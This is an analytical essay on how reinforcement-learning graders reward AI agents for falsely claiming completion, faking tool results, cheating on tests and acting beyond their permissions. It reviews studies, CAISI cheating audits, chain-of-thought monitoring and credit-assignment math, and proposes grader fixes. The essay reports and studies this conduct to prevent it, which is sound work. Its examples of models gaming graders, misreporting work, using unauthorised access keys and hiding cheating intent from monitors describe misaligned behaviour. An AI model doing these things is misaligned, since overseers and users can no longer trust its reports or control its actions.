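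Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and added distractions, but the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more on them. Thaman attributes the increase to complexity, since a shortcut becomes more attractive as honest work gets harder.

The extra chances to err could explain much of the same result. A successful honest run took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. If *r* is the cheating rate on standard tasks and the risk per call stays the same, the rate on hard tasks should be

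$$1-(1-r)^{23/12}$$

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks, predicted from the extra calls | Hard tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The extra calls would account for the entire increase in the three models that cheated most. The other three cheated more than the calculation predicts, which fits Thaman's explanation better, though Sonnet's increase could be chance. The calculation is rough because the medians cover honest runs from all the models, and runs with cheating may be shorter. Each model's rate of cheating per call would be a better test.

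### Two accounts of how training could do this

If training is responsible, it could have produced false claims in two ways. One is specification gaming, in which the agent learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. For example, the agent claimed to have checked twelve templates when it had opened five, and the grader gave it a good score.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns the wrong lesson from scores that may have been accurate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example from a video game. An agent earned a reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, but it learned to run to the right. Running to the right always led to the coin in training, so nothing there revealed the difference. Similarly, an agent could learn to write "everything is done" when its work is finished and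 carry that habit over to unfinished work.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It finishes 40, reports each as complete and scores 1 on each. It leaves 60 unfinished, claims completion on 18 of them and admits that the other 42 are unfinished. An accurate grader gives all 60 a score of 0. Claims of completion then score an average of 40/58, or 0.69, while admissions score 0. Training on these scores favors claiming completion overall, even though a claim scores no higher than an admission when the work is unfinished. False claims become more common to the extent that the model treats finished and unfinished work alike.

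If the grader instead accepts even a fifth of the false claims, false claims get more reward on average than admissions, and the agent would learn to make them even if it treated the two kinds of work separately.

The two accounts make different predictions.

| What a developer can examine | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unfinished training episodes | False claims earned more than admissions | Both earned the same, or such episodes were very rare |
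| Retraining on the same tasks with an accurate grader | False claims become much rarer | False claims largely remain |
| Where the trained agent makes false claims | Mainly in work that the grader couldn't check | Also in easily checked work, if the situation was rare in training |

The middle prediction depends on how the accurate grader scores a false claim. If the grader scores a false claim lower than an admission, and training includes enough unfinished episodes, training with that grader would also correct goal misgeneralization.

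### Evidence for each account

Graders do make such mistakes when developers train agents. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that earned rewards by recovering the solution from copies left in their environment, for example in a project's version history or in installed packages. During an early training run, agents did this in 12.33% of all attempts on one group of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward.

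These percentages imply that an attempt that copied the solution was 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. If *s* is the share of all attempts that earned a reward, attempts with copying succeeded at a rate of 0.4284*s*/0.1233, or 3.47*s*, and the others at 0.5716*s*/0.8767, or 0.65*s*. The agents may have copied more often on certain tasks, so the ratio doesn't precisely measure how much copying helped, but training would clearly have favored copying until the developers removed the leaks.

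In the same project, the model that graded agents was too lenient about invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated collapses in the agents' reward. The developers made the checks stricter, shortened the episodes and ended an episode with zero reward after a malformed call. Training then remained stable for the 100 steps they report. Because they changed episode length and grading together, we can't tell from this run how much length had contributed to the collapses.

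Other results fit goal misgeneralization. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, "correct" was the right answer for half of the functions, and rewarding it there also made the model more likely to call buggy functions correct. Under some simplifying assumptions, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions only when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

Here *p̃* is the model's current success rate, weighted toward functions on which it still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from functions that are correct. The pull is strongest early in training. In runs where honesty was rewarded only slightly more than bluffing, the models almost stopped giving honest answers about buggy functions, then recovered. In the only run trained on buggy functions alone, honesty rose from the start.

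So rewarding a true statement in one situation can make a false one more common in another. The models recovered because finding a bug earned more reward than bluffing. An agent that gets zero reward for an honest admission has no such incentive. This could also explain why lying increased after ordinary coding training in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, but that study didn't isolate the cause, and grading mistakes could have contributed.

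### Learning what the grader rewards

An agent could also learn to do whatever the grader seems to reward, which is a more flexible goal than repeating a particular claim. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, looked for this goal in checkpoints of o3. The checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they reversed the preferences. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

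Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

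The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew over training, but this doesn't mean that training made the model break promises more often. Before it read the documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise considerably more than 40% of the time.

The later checkpoint may simply have learned more from the documents. To test this, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's supposed preference against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 coding tests and four checkpoints, the models increasingly sided with the grader. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the models' behavior changed much less over training. If later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents, those conflicts should also have had a growing effect. The trend toward the grader was weaker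 on some tests, and the researchers don't know why.

A model that had only learned to claim completion wouldn't respond so strongly to information about the grader. But the result fits both accounts of how training went wrong. Pleasing the grader earns reward if the grader is easily fooled, and also if it is accurate, because pleasing an accurate grader usually requires doing the work. With an accurate grader, nothing in training would distinguish an agent that wants to help the user from one that wants a good grade.

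Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen this goal. In a test of coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating shifted by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points. As with o3, the researchers compared different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning, not different episode lengths.

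The two accounts can also describe successive stages of the same process. According to Thaman, researchers at Anthropic (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that learns to cheat in coding tasks with tools can then behave badly in other situations. In some tests, it engaged in sabotage or pretended to share its developers' aims. If both accounts hold, a grading error would teach the model to cheat in one kind of training task, and the cheating could then generalize to false reports in tasks that were graded accurately.

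A laboratory can look for the grading error in its training records. For unfinished episodes of the same tasks, it would compare the average score of final messages that claimed completion with the average score of those that reported unfinished work. If the false claims scored higher, the grader was rewarding them. Individual cases, such as the reward OpenAI's agent earned for its unauthorized change to a social media post, show that training sometimes rewarded misbehavior, but not how often or whether longer episodes made it more likely.

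## Changing what the grader sees and rewards

If false claims scored higher than honest admissions in a laboratory's training records, the laboratory has to change its grader or its reward. Showing the grader more of each episode helps it detect misbehavior, but this changes what the agent learns only if misbehavior then earns less reward than the honest alternative.

### What the grader inspects

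The table shows which of the four behaviors a grader could catch with different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Main cost | Overclaiming | Fabricated tool use | Out-of-scope actions | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | Very little | Only if the message contradicts itself | Only if the invented result is visibly wrong | Only if the agent mentions them | Only if the agent mentions it |
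| End state | Defining success in advance | Only claims about the result | Only results that a rerun can contradict | Only lasting changes | No |
| Full transcript | A second model's reading time | Yes | Yes, if software marks the tool output | Yes, if the grader knows the permissions | Yes |
| Claims matched to tool records | Reliable logs and a list of claims | Yes, but not silence about gaps | Yes | Only if the agent makes a claim about them | Only if the agent makes a claim about it |

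The final message takes the least effort to grade and is the easiest evidence to exploit. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback improved models' ability to convince raters more than it improved their accuracy.

An end-state check is easy to run once someone has written it. Independent checks may also discourage false claims, since false claims of success were rare in the telecom tasks where customers could test the repair themselves. A program can catch side effects by comparing snapshots, taken before and after the episode, of everything the agent could change. In the invoice task, this would reveal the deleted templates, but the grader would need an access log to detect the use of a colleague's access key, because reading a key changes nothing.

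Reading whole transcripts takes more computing power. OpenAI monitors its models with classifiers that inspect their internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A grader that read every transcript in full could add more, because OpenAI's investigators examine only the cases that the classifiers pass on.

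Agents may also tamper with the transcript if they expect a grader to read it. Smyth's team cites METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. This makes it more important to prevent agents from altering the record. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

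Matching claims to records takes less work than judging a whole transcript, but a grader that starts from the agent's claims can't catch a gap in the work that the agent doesn't mention. About a third of the misleading reviews on OverclaimBench didn't mention the gap. The grader should therefore also look for a record of each thing the user asked for.

### Rewarding honest admission

After o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or needed a network connection that was missing. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return errors, or removed something the request depended on, such as an image.

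Impossible tasks are easy to grade. The developer knows in advance that any claim to have completed one is false, so the grader can reject the claim without working out what the agent did.

OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 64 to 90% less often than o3 on tests that resembled this training. On coding tasks, it was less deceptive for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, for example because they lack necessary information. o3 declined 44% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 53%, so failures to decline fell by 16%.

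This suggests the benefit was greatest in situations close to the training tasks. The evidence is limited because the two models differ in other ways and OpenAI didn't publish a version of gpt-5-thinking without this training.

The monitor that found less deception in ordinary use also makes mistakes. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception is rarer outside that set, a smaller share of its flags would be correct in ordinary use.

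None of these results shows whether the model now admits failure too readily. A model that always replied "I can't complete this" would never falsely claim success, and it would score perfectly on AbstentionBench, which counts only the questions it should decline. To test for this, a developer can pair each impossible task with a possible one. In one version of the invoice task, the package server denies access, and in the other it supplies the calendar package. An agent that reports failure in both versions is giving up even when the task is possible.

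### From impossible tasks to tedious ones

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after introducing this remedy, but these models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, compared with 75% for the other nine models combined.

The difference comes from how often the models failed to mention that a review was incomplete. The GPT-5.6 models said nothing about it in 45% of incomplete reviews, compared with 21% for the other models. They falsely claimed a full review in 48%, slightly less than the other models' 55%. Rewarding admissions may have discouraged false claims without teaching the models to volunteer what they had left out. OpenAI's software or other parts of the training could also explain the pattern, and OpenAI hasn't published how much of the remedy it kept for GPT-5.6.

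An agent that learns to report honestly on impossible tasks may not do the same on tedious ones. A disabled tool usually produces some sign of trouble, such as an error, but an agent that stops after opening 74 of 240 proofs does so by choice, without anything interrupting it. An honest report on the unfinished task also has to say exactly what remains, which is harder than saying that a task can't be done.

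The reward is harder to set, too. Let *f* be the average reward for trying to finish the work, after any length penalty and allowing for the chance of failure. As before, *r* is the reward for an honest admission, *q* is the chance that a false claim fools the grader, and *c* is the penalty if it doesn't. The agent has an incentive both to do the work and to report any gap honestly only when

$$f>r>q-(1-q)c$$

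On an impossible task, the agent can't earn anything by finishing, so only the right-hand condition matters, as in the earlier comparison of claiming and admitting.

Now suppose the agent can finish the review, and trying to do so earns 0.7 on average. If false claims succeed 20% of the time, earning 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, they earn 0.2 on average. The reward for admitting that the review is unfinished then has to lie between 0.2 and 0.7, because a higher one would teach the agent to stop early and admit it. If the review is so long that trying to finish earns only 0.15 on average, no reward for admission works, because any reward below 0.2 favors false claims and any reward above 0.15 favors giving up. The developer then has to catch more false claims or penalize them. A penalty of 0.25 for each false claim that fails would reduce their average reward to 0, and any reward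 for admission between 0 and 0.15 would then work.

The grader could also reward the agent for the share of the work it completed, provided that the agent reports that share accurately. An agent that reviewed 74 of 240 proofs and said so would receive a reward of 0.31, and each further proof would add about 0.004. The agent would have an incentive to continue as long as any penalty for reviewing the next proof was smaller than that. This only works when a program can count the completed parts, and it could encourage skimming, since the program might count a proof that the agent opened but didn't check.

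Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough, because they think all training after pretraining pushes models to appear finished. They cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Standard safety training removed the resulting misbehavior in chat-like tests, but not in tests with agents.

### Penalties for side effects

Rewarding admissions doesn't discourage an agent from using a colleague's access key, so the reward also has to account for what the agent does along the way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a simple version of this for evaluations in late 2025. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests stating the rules in the task, having a language model check each attempt for violations,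 and automatically failing attempts that break the rules.

In training, giving detected use of the key a score of zero may not remove its advantage. In the earlier example, using the key raised the pass rate from 30% to 45%, so the grader would have to catch a third of the cases to cancel that gain. If detected use scored −1 instead, catching a little over 10% would be enough. When the grader catches a share *m* of the cases, the average score from using the key is 0.45(1 − *m*) − *m*, which falls below 0.30 when *m* exceeds 0.15/1.45.

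A penalty that is too large can make an agent useless. Suppose the agent can ask the user before acting, at a cost of *a*. Let *w* be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, *d* the penalty, *m* the share of unwanted actions that the grader catches, and *e* the share of permitted actions that it flags by mistake. Asking pays better than acting when

$$d\left[wm+(1-w)e\right]>a$$

If asking the user reduces the agent's reward by 0.05, and the grader catches half of unwanted actions without ever flagging permitted ones, a penalty of 1 leads the agent to ask when there is more than a 10% chance that the user would object. With a penalty of 10, it asks when the chance exceeds 1%, so the user gets many needless questions. If the grader also flags 2% of permitted actions, a penalty of 10 reduces the reward for permitted actions by 0.2 on average, four times as much as asking does. The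 agent then gets the most reward by asking before every action, even when it has clear permission. If it can't ask, it has an incentive to refuse the task.

Clearer rules reduce these false accusations. In tests on CVE-Bench, where an agent attacks a program through a known security flaw, CAISI originally told agents to use only the information provided. It later decided that downloading the program's source code was reasonable, since human researchers would often do so. It rewrote the rule to allow this but still forbid looking up details of the flaw. Such updates also led to fewer false alarms from the models that review transcripts for CAISI.

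Developers also need training tasks in which the agent clearly has permission to act, so that needless questions and refusals lower its score. Penalizing an agent for breaking a rule doesn't help if it has forgotten the rule, so OpenAI also trained its long-running model to remember instructions.

### Refusing the claim unless the check ran

A developer can also have software determine whether a task is complete. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system in which a language model first turns the request into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. A scheduler then starts a new session for each piece of work and gives the agent only a saved record of its progress. The system marks the task "done" only if every check has run and passed. Otherwise it stops and records why, which Deng calls an honest stall.

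In the invoice task, one check could require 240 passing tests, and another could require the log to show that the agent opened all twelve templates. An agent that opened only five templates could not mark the task as done, no matter what it wrote.

Deng proves that this design never produces a false success if three conditions hold. Each check must pass only if its step is complete, the software must mark a task "done" only if every check passes, and the checks together must cover everything the user asked for. The proof is that if the software marks a task "done", every check passed, so every step is complete, and together the steps fulfill the request.

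The condition most likely to fail is that the checks cover the whole request, because a language model writes them. In an early test, a weak model turned a request for a file called "hello.py" into checks for "hellopy.py". It also wrote only one check for a list of dangerous file paths that a program had to reject. The agent passed these checks and the system reported success, but the work failed a hidden test. Deng therefore added an audit that runs before the agent starts. A 61-line script compares the wording of the request with the checks, and a second model then looks for omissions the script missed.

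The main experiment used 20 small programming tasks and 50 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Three models attempted each task five times with each of three systems, for 3,150 runs in total. Reflexion has an agent reflect on its attempts and try again. StateFlow also divides the work into steps, but it doesn't require a passing check before the agent reports success. Deng calls it "fabrication" when the system reports success but a hidden test rejects the work. This is false success, and it doesn't have to involve invented tool use.

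| Result of 1,050 runs per system | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work, reported as done | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Correct work, not reported as done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| False success | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| False success as a share of all runs | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| False success as a share of "done" reports | 11% | 48% | 47% |

(Deng's table lists 85 correct reports for Goal-Autopilot, but the percentages and the total number of runs imply 80.)

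Goal-Autopilot reduced the rate of false success across all runs by a factor of 26 compared with StateFlow. Among runs reported as "done", the improvement was closer to a factor of four, from about one false report in two to one in nine. Reflexion had a much lower rate of false success than StateFlow across all runs, but its reports of success were just as unreliable.

Goal-Autopilot achieved this partly by doing much less. It completed none of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs and stalled in 745 of them. Deng attributes this to the models' abilities and a ten-minute limit. But the audit blocked 866 of the system's 928 stalled runs before the agent did anything. Only 183 of the stalls were on the small tasks, so the audit blocked at least 683 (91%) of the SWE-bench Lite runs this way.

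This also weakens Deng's claim that the comparison with StateFlow isolates the effect of requiring a check to pass, because most of the difference may come from refusing to start. The audit can also be too strict. In a smaller experiment, it blocked 7 of 35 runs in which the agent would have produced correct work.

All ten false successes came from the strongest of the three models, although its false success rate still fell from 64.6% with StateFlow to 2.9%. This pattern suggests that the checks need to become more thorough as models get better at producing work that looks right.

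If an agent working overnight stops and admits it hasn't finished, that may be acceptable because someone can take over in the morning, whereas a wrong repair might already be in use by then. The same rule could help in training by making false claims less likely to earn reward. But if the agent wrote the checks and training rewarded every "done", the agent would have an incentive to write easy checks. The developer, or a model that doesn't share the reward, should write them instead.

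### Linking claims to evidence

Some claims, such as that a report's conclusions follow from its data, are hard to turn into a pass-or-fail check, but a reviewer can still trace them to the work behind them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that runs alongside an agent and turns its session into a graph. A fixed program copies the messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into steps and adds labeled links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer starts from a claim in the final message and follows the links back to the original records.

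In one example, Kim's team asked an agent to add a route-finding function to NetworkX, an established software library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handled missing locations, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which run had tested the original function and which had tested the safeguard, so a reviewer could see how much of the claim each test supported.

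The researchers present two such sessions and give no accuracy figures. They warn that the groups and links can be incomplete or wrong because a model creates them. Developers who use such a graph in training should therefore base the score on the copied records and use the model's links only to guide human reviewers.

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) measured how well an agent can match claims to evidence, using 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections. The agent flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was missing, mixed or contradictory (89%), but it also flagged 295 of the 900 supported claims (33%).

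Those error rates may suit a system that sends doubtful claims back to an author, but they would be a problem in a reward. If 10% of an agent's claims lacked support, fewer than one flag in four would be correct. Penalizing every flagged claim would mostly punish supported claims and could teach the agent to say less about its work. Matching claims to agents' tool records might be easier, since a log can show directly whether the agent opened a file.

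### Keeping private reasoning out of the reward

Reasoning models often write down what they intend to do, so their private reasoning can reveal more than their actions. In tests of gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI found that monitors that could read the reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors limited to actions. This may be a reason to let the grader read the reasoning too, and to lower the score when the model plans to cheat.

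OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* examined penalizing thoughts about cheating in a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. According to Intelligibberish's *Punish an AI for Cheating and It Learns to Hide* (2026), the penalty replaced open statements like "Let's hack this" with opaque reasoning that led to the same cheating. The researchers concluded that the penalty could improve performance in the short run but did not eliminate all misbehavior and could teach a model to hide its intent. They advised against strong training pressure on the reasoning of advanced models.

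A simple example shows how both effects can occur. Suppose cheating passes the tests 80% of the time and honest work 30%, and the grader gives zero whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. If the model initially mentions it in 95% of the episodes where it cheats, cheating earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, compared with 0.3 for honest work, so cheating becomes rarer at first. But cheating without mentioning it earns an average of 0.8, more than either alternative. Once training has reinforced those episodes enough, cheating can become common again without leaving evidence in the reasoning.

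OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines therefore hide the model's reasoning from automated graders but still let a separate monitor read it. Graders should instead penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company evaluates during training how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions.

When a monitor finds cheating, developers can repair the task or the grader. They should be careful about discarding every flagged episode, because that would favor cheating that the model doesn't mention, much as giving those episodes a score of zero would.

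Laboratories have found it difficult to keep graders from seeing models' reasoning. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's reasoning to the reward, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some recent models, looked for signs that monitoring had become less reliable, and presented evidence that it had not. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of that evidence.

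Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the output. In the 2025 research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalized a model for using the word "detector" in its output and checked whether the word also became rarer in its reasoning. They conclude that training on the output alone can make the reasoning less revealing. Developers should therefore measure whether a monitor can still detect misbehavior after training, even if the grader never saw the reasoning.

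### Looking for loopholes in tasks and graders

All these rewards depend on tasks working as the developer intended. CAISI searched the records of its own evaluations for cheating. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating as succeeding in a way the evaluator didn't intend, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. This definition suits an audit because the reviewer doesn't have to decide what the agent knew.

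CAISI found two kinds of problem. In solution contamination, the agent finds an answer it shouldn't have. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 looked up published answers or walkthroughs three times, and o3 did so once. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding.

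Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. It also altered the test files in eight cases, but this never worked because the scoring system restored the originals. Even a 1% success rate would matter in training, because a run of 100 million attempts would reward about a million such solutions.

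Several models exploited the same few CVE-Bench tasks, which suggests those tasks are faulty. Developers should fix such tasks before training a model to avoid the exploit.

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used three language models as reviewers. Each reviewer got the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. It rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case in its published results.

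CAISI started with overly suspicious reviewers and then removed the false alarms, because it would never have seen the cases that a lenient reviewer missed. Disagreements between reviewers helped it find unclear rules. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable, especially on puzzles where the answer can be hidden in many ways. CAISI acknowledges that it may still have missed some cheating.

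The fixes are mostly simple. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations without internet access, and it lets security agents install packages and visit only approved sites. It also advises evaluators to remove files and version histories that contain the answer, protect the files used in scoring, and add tests the agent can't see. Each restriction can also block a legitimate method, so CAISI recommends checking how agents use a resource before removing it.

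Developers can apply the same process to training tasks before a run and to samples of high-scoring episodes during it. They should also look at failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found much more often than successful ones. A failed attempt can show developers which loophole a more capable model might find, even if the attempt earns no reward.

Outsiders are also beginning to examine training incentives. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. It will assess whether training gave models an incentive to covertly work against their developers, and it plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't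 ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. An agent can overclaim without working against its developers, so the assessment may not cover ordinary overclaiming.

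## Dividing credit among the turns

A developer can also leave the grader as it is and change how training divides the score among the turns. Zhang's survey counts 56 methods of doing this for language models. Dividing the score more finely can keep training from reinforcing useless turns in a successful episode, but it discourages the agent from inventing a test result only if part of the score depends on whether the result was real.

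### One invented result, five ways to assign credit

Suppose the invoice request ends by asking how many of the 240 tests pass after the repair. In one attempt, the agent finds the function, corrects it and runs the tests. Of these, 238 pass and two can't start because the calendar package is missing. On its fourth turn, the agent uses a file editor to save a report reading "240 passed", which no run produced, and then answers "240". The grader compares this answer with one that the developer recorded on a machine that has the package, where all 240 tests pass, so the attempt scores 1.

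GRPO gives every turn equal credit. If three of eight attempts pass, as in the earlier example, the search, the repair and the invented report all get +1.29.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older training method, usually relies on a critic that predicts the final score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, apply the standard formulas to whole turns:

$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V_{k+1}-V_k,\qquad A_k=\delta_k+\gamma\lambda A_{k+1}$$

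Here *r* is any reward given on turn *k*, *V* is the critic's prediction before the turn, and γ and λ reduce the influence of later turns. Suppose the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after the invented report, because clean reports have usually preceded high scores. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, the final answer gets 0.1 in credit and the invented report gets 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.50. If the real test run lowered the prediction from 0.6 to 0.5, it gets only 0.37.

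GiGPO, which *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* introduced in 2025, compares actions that several attempts took from the same state. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), the example is a shopping site where attempts reach the same page of results and then open the first item, open the second or move to the next page. *State2State* (2026) gives the combined credit as

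$$A(a_t)=A^E(\tau)+\omega A^S(a_t)$$

where *A*ᴱ is the attempt's GRPO advantage, *A*ˢ compares the action with others from the same state, and ω is a weight. Suppose four of the eight invoice attempts reach the same state after the test run. Two save the invented report and score 1, while two report 238 passes and score 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If GiGPO normalizes these scores as GRPO does, the invented report gets +1 from this comparison and, with ω at 1, +2.29 in total. An honest report gets −1.77.

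MT-GRPO, or multi-turn GRPO, comes from *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025). It uses rewards for individual turns as well as for the outcome, and calculates an advantage from each. A simple way to combine the two is

$$A_k=A^I_k+\alpha A^O$$

where *A*ᴵ comes from the turn's reward, *A*ᴼ from the final score, and α is a weight. Suppose the turn reward is 1 for saving a report in which every test passes. Among the same four attempts, the invented reports earn 1 and the honest ones 0, so an invented report gets 1 + 1.29, or +2.29, with α at 1.

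Suppose a program compares the report with the test log and rewards only accurate reports. The invented report gets −1 + 1.29, or +0.29, which is still slightly more than the honest report's +0.23, because the mistaken final score outweighs the accurate turn reward. Halving α changes the credit to −0.35 for the invented report and +0.61 for the honest one. A larger penalty for the invented report wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

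The method also takes a lot of compute because it needs a group of samples at every turn. Eight samples at each of four turns would make 8⁴, or 4,096, branches. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses the name MT-GRPO for a different method, which copies the final reward to every turn.

*TRACE* assigns credit according to how much each tool call raises the probability of the reference answer. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates the average log-probability ℓ of that answer's tokens after *k* tool calls. The next call gets

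$$\delta_k=\log\frac{-\ell_k+\epsilon}{-\ell_{k+1}+\epsilon}$$

with ε set to 0.1 in training. A call that halves the remaining gap gets log 2, or 0.69, and a call that leaves it unchanged gets nothing.

Suppose the frozen model assigns "240" a probability of 10% after the test run and 90% after the agent saves the invented report. If the answer is a single token, the credit is log(2.403/0.205), or 2.46. *TRACE* adds the GRPO advantage, plus an extra share of it for the last few calls. With the published settings, the total is 1.29 + 0.2 × (2.46 + 2 × 0.8 × 1.29), or +2.20. The agent never sees the reference answer, but it can easily guess that all 240 tests should pass.

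The table compares these credits with what the invented report would get if the developer had recorded the reference answer on the agent's machine. The reference would then be 238, so the two honest attempts would pass and the two invented ones would fail. The right-hand column again assumes that three of eight attempts pass. It also assumes that the invented report lowers the critic's prediction from 0.5 to 0.1 and the probability of "238" from 90% to 10%.

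| Method | Invented report, reference answer 240 | Invented report, reference answer 238 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| PPO with a critic | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| GiGPO | +2.29 | −1.77 |
| MT-GRPO, turn reward based on the report | +2.29 | +0.23 |
| MT-GRPO, turn reward based on the test log | +0.29 | −1.77 |
| *TRACE* | +2.20 | −1.51 |

The methods use different scales, so credit sizes are comparable only within a row. Correcting the reference answer makes the credit negative in every row except one. In that row, the turn reward treats the invented report as valid, which outweighs an accurate final grade.

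Dividing a mistaken grade differently among the turns doesn't correct it. If a method splits a positive advantage using weights of zero or more, no turn can get negative credit. A critic can give negative credit, but only to a turn that lowers the predicted score, and a report that fools the grader raises that score. The test log helps because it contains information that the final grade lacks.

### Results on search and simulated tasks

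*TRACE* tested its method on questions that require evidence from several documents. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They could search a fixed collection of documents, open one or look for a phrase in it, with up to 60 tool calls per episode. Every training method used the same starting models, questions, tools and final reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection, and the average over four benchmarks, three of which use the live web.

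| Method | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| *TRACE* | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

*TRACE* beat GRPO on all four benchmarks at both model sizes, but GRPO, which gives every turn equal credit, was enough to produce most of the improvement. For the smaller model on BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO accounts for 22.8 of the 28.4 points gained.

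Increasing the weight of the turn credit raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.6%, but increasing it further lowered accuracy to 31.1%. Looking too many calls ahead reduced accuracy to 28.9%, below GRPO's. Each setting was tested in one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

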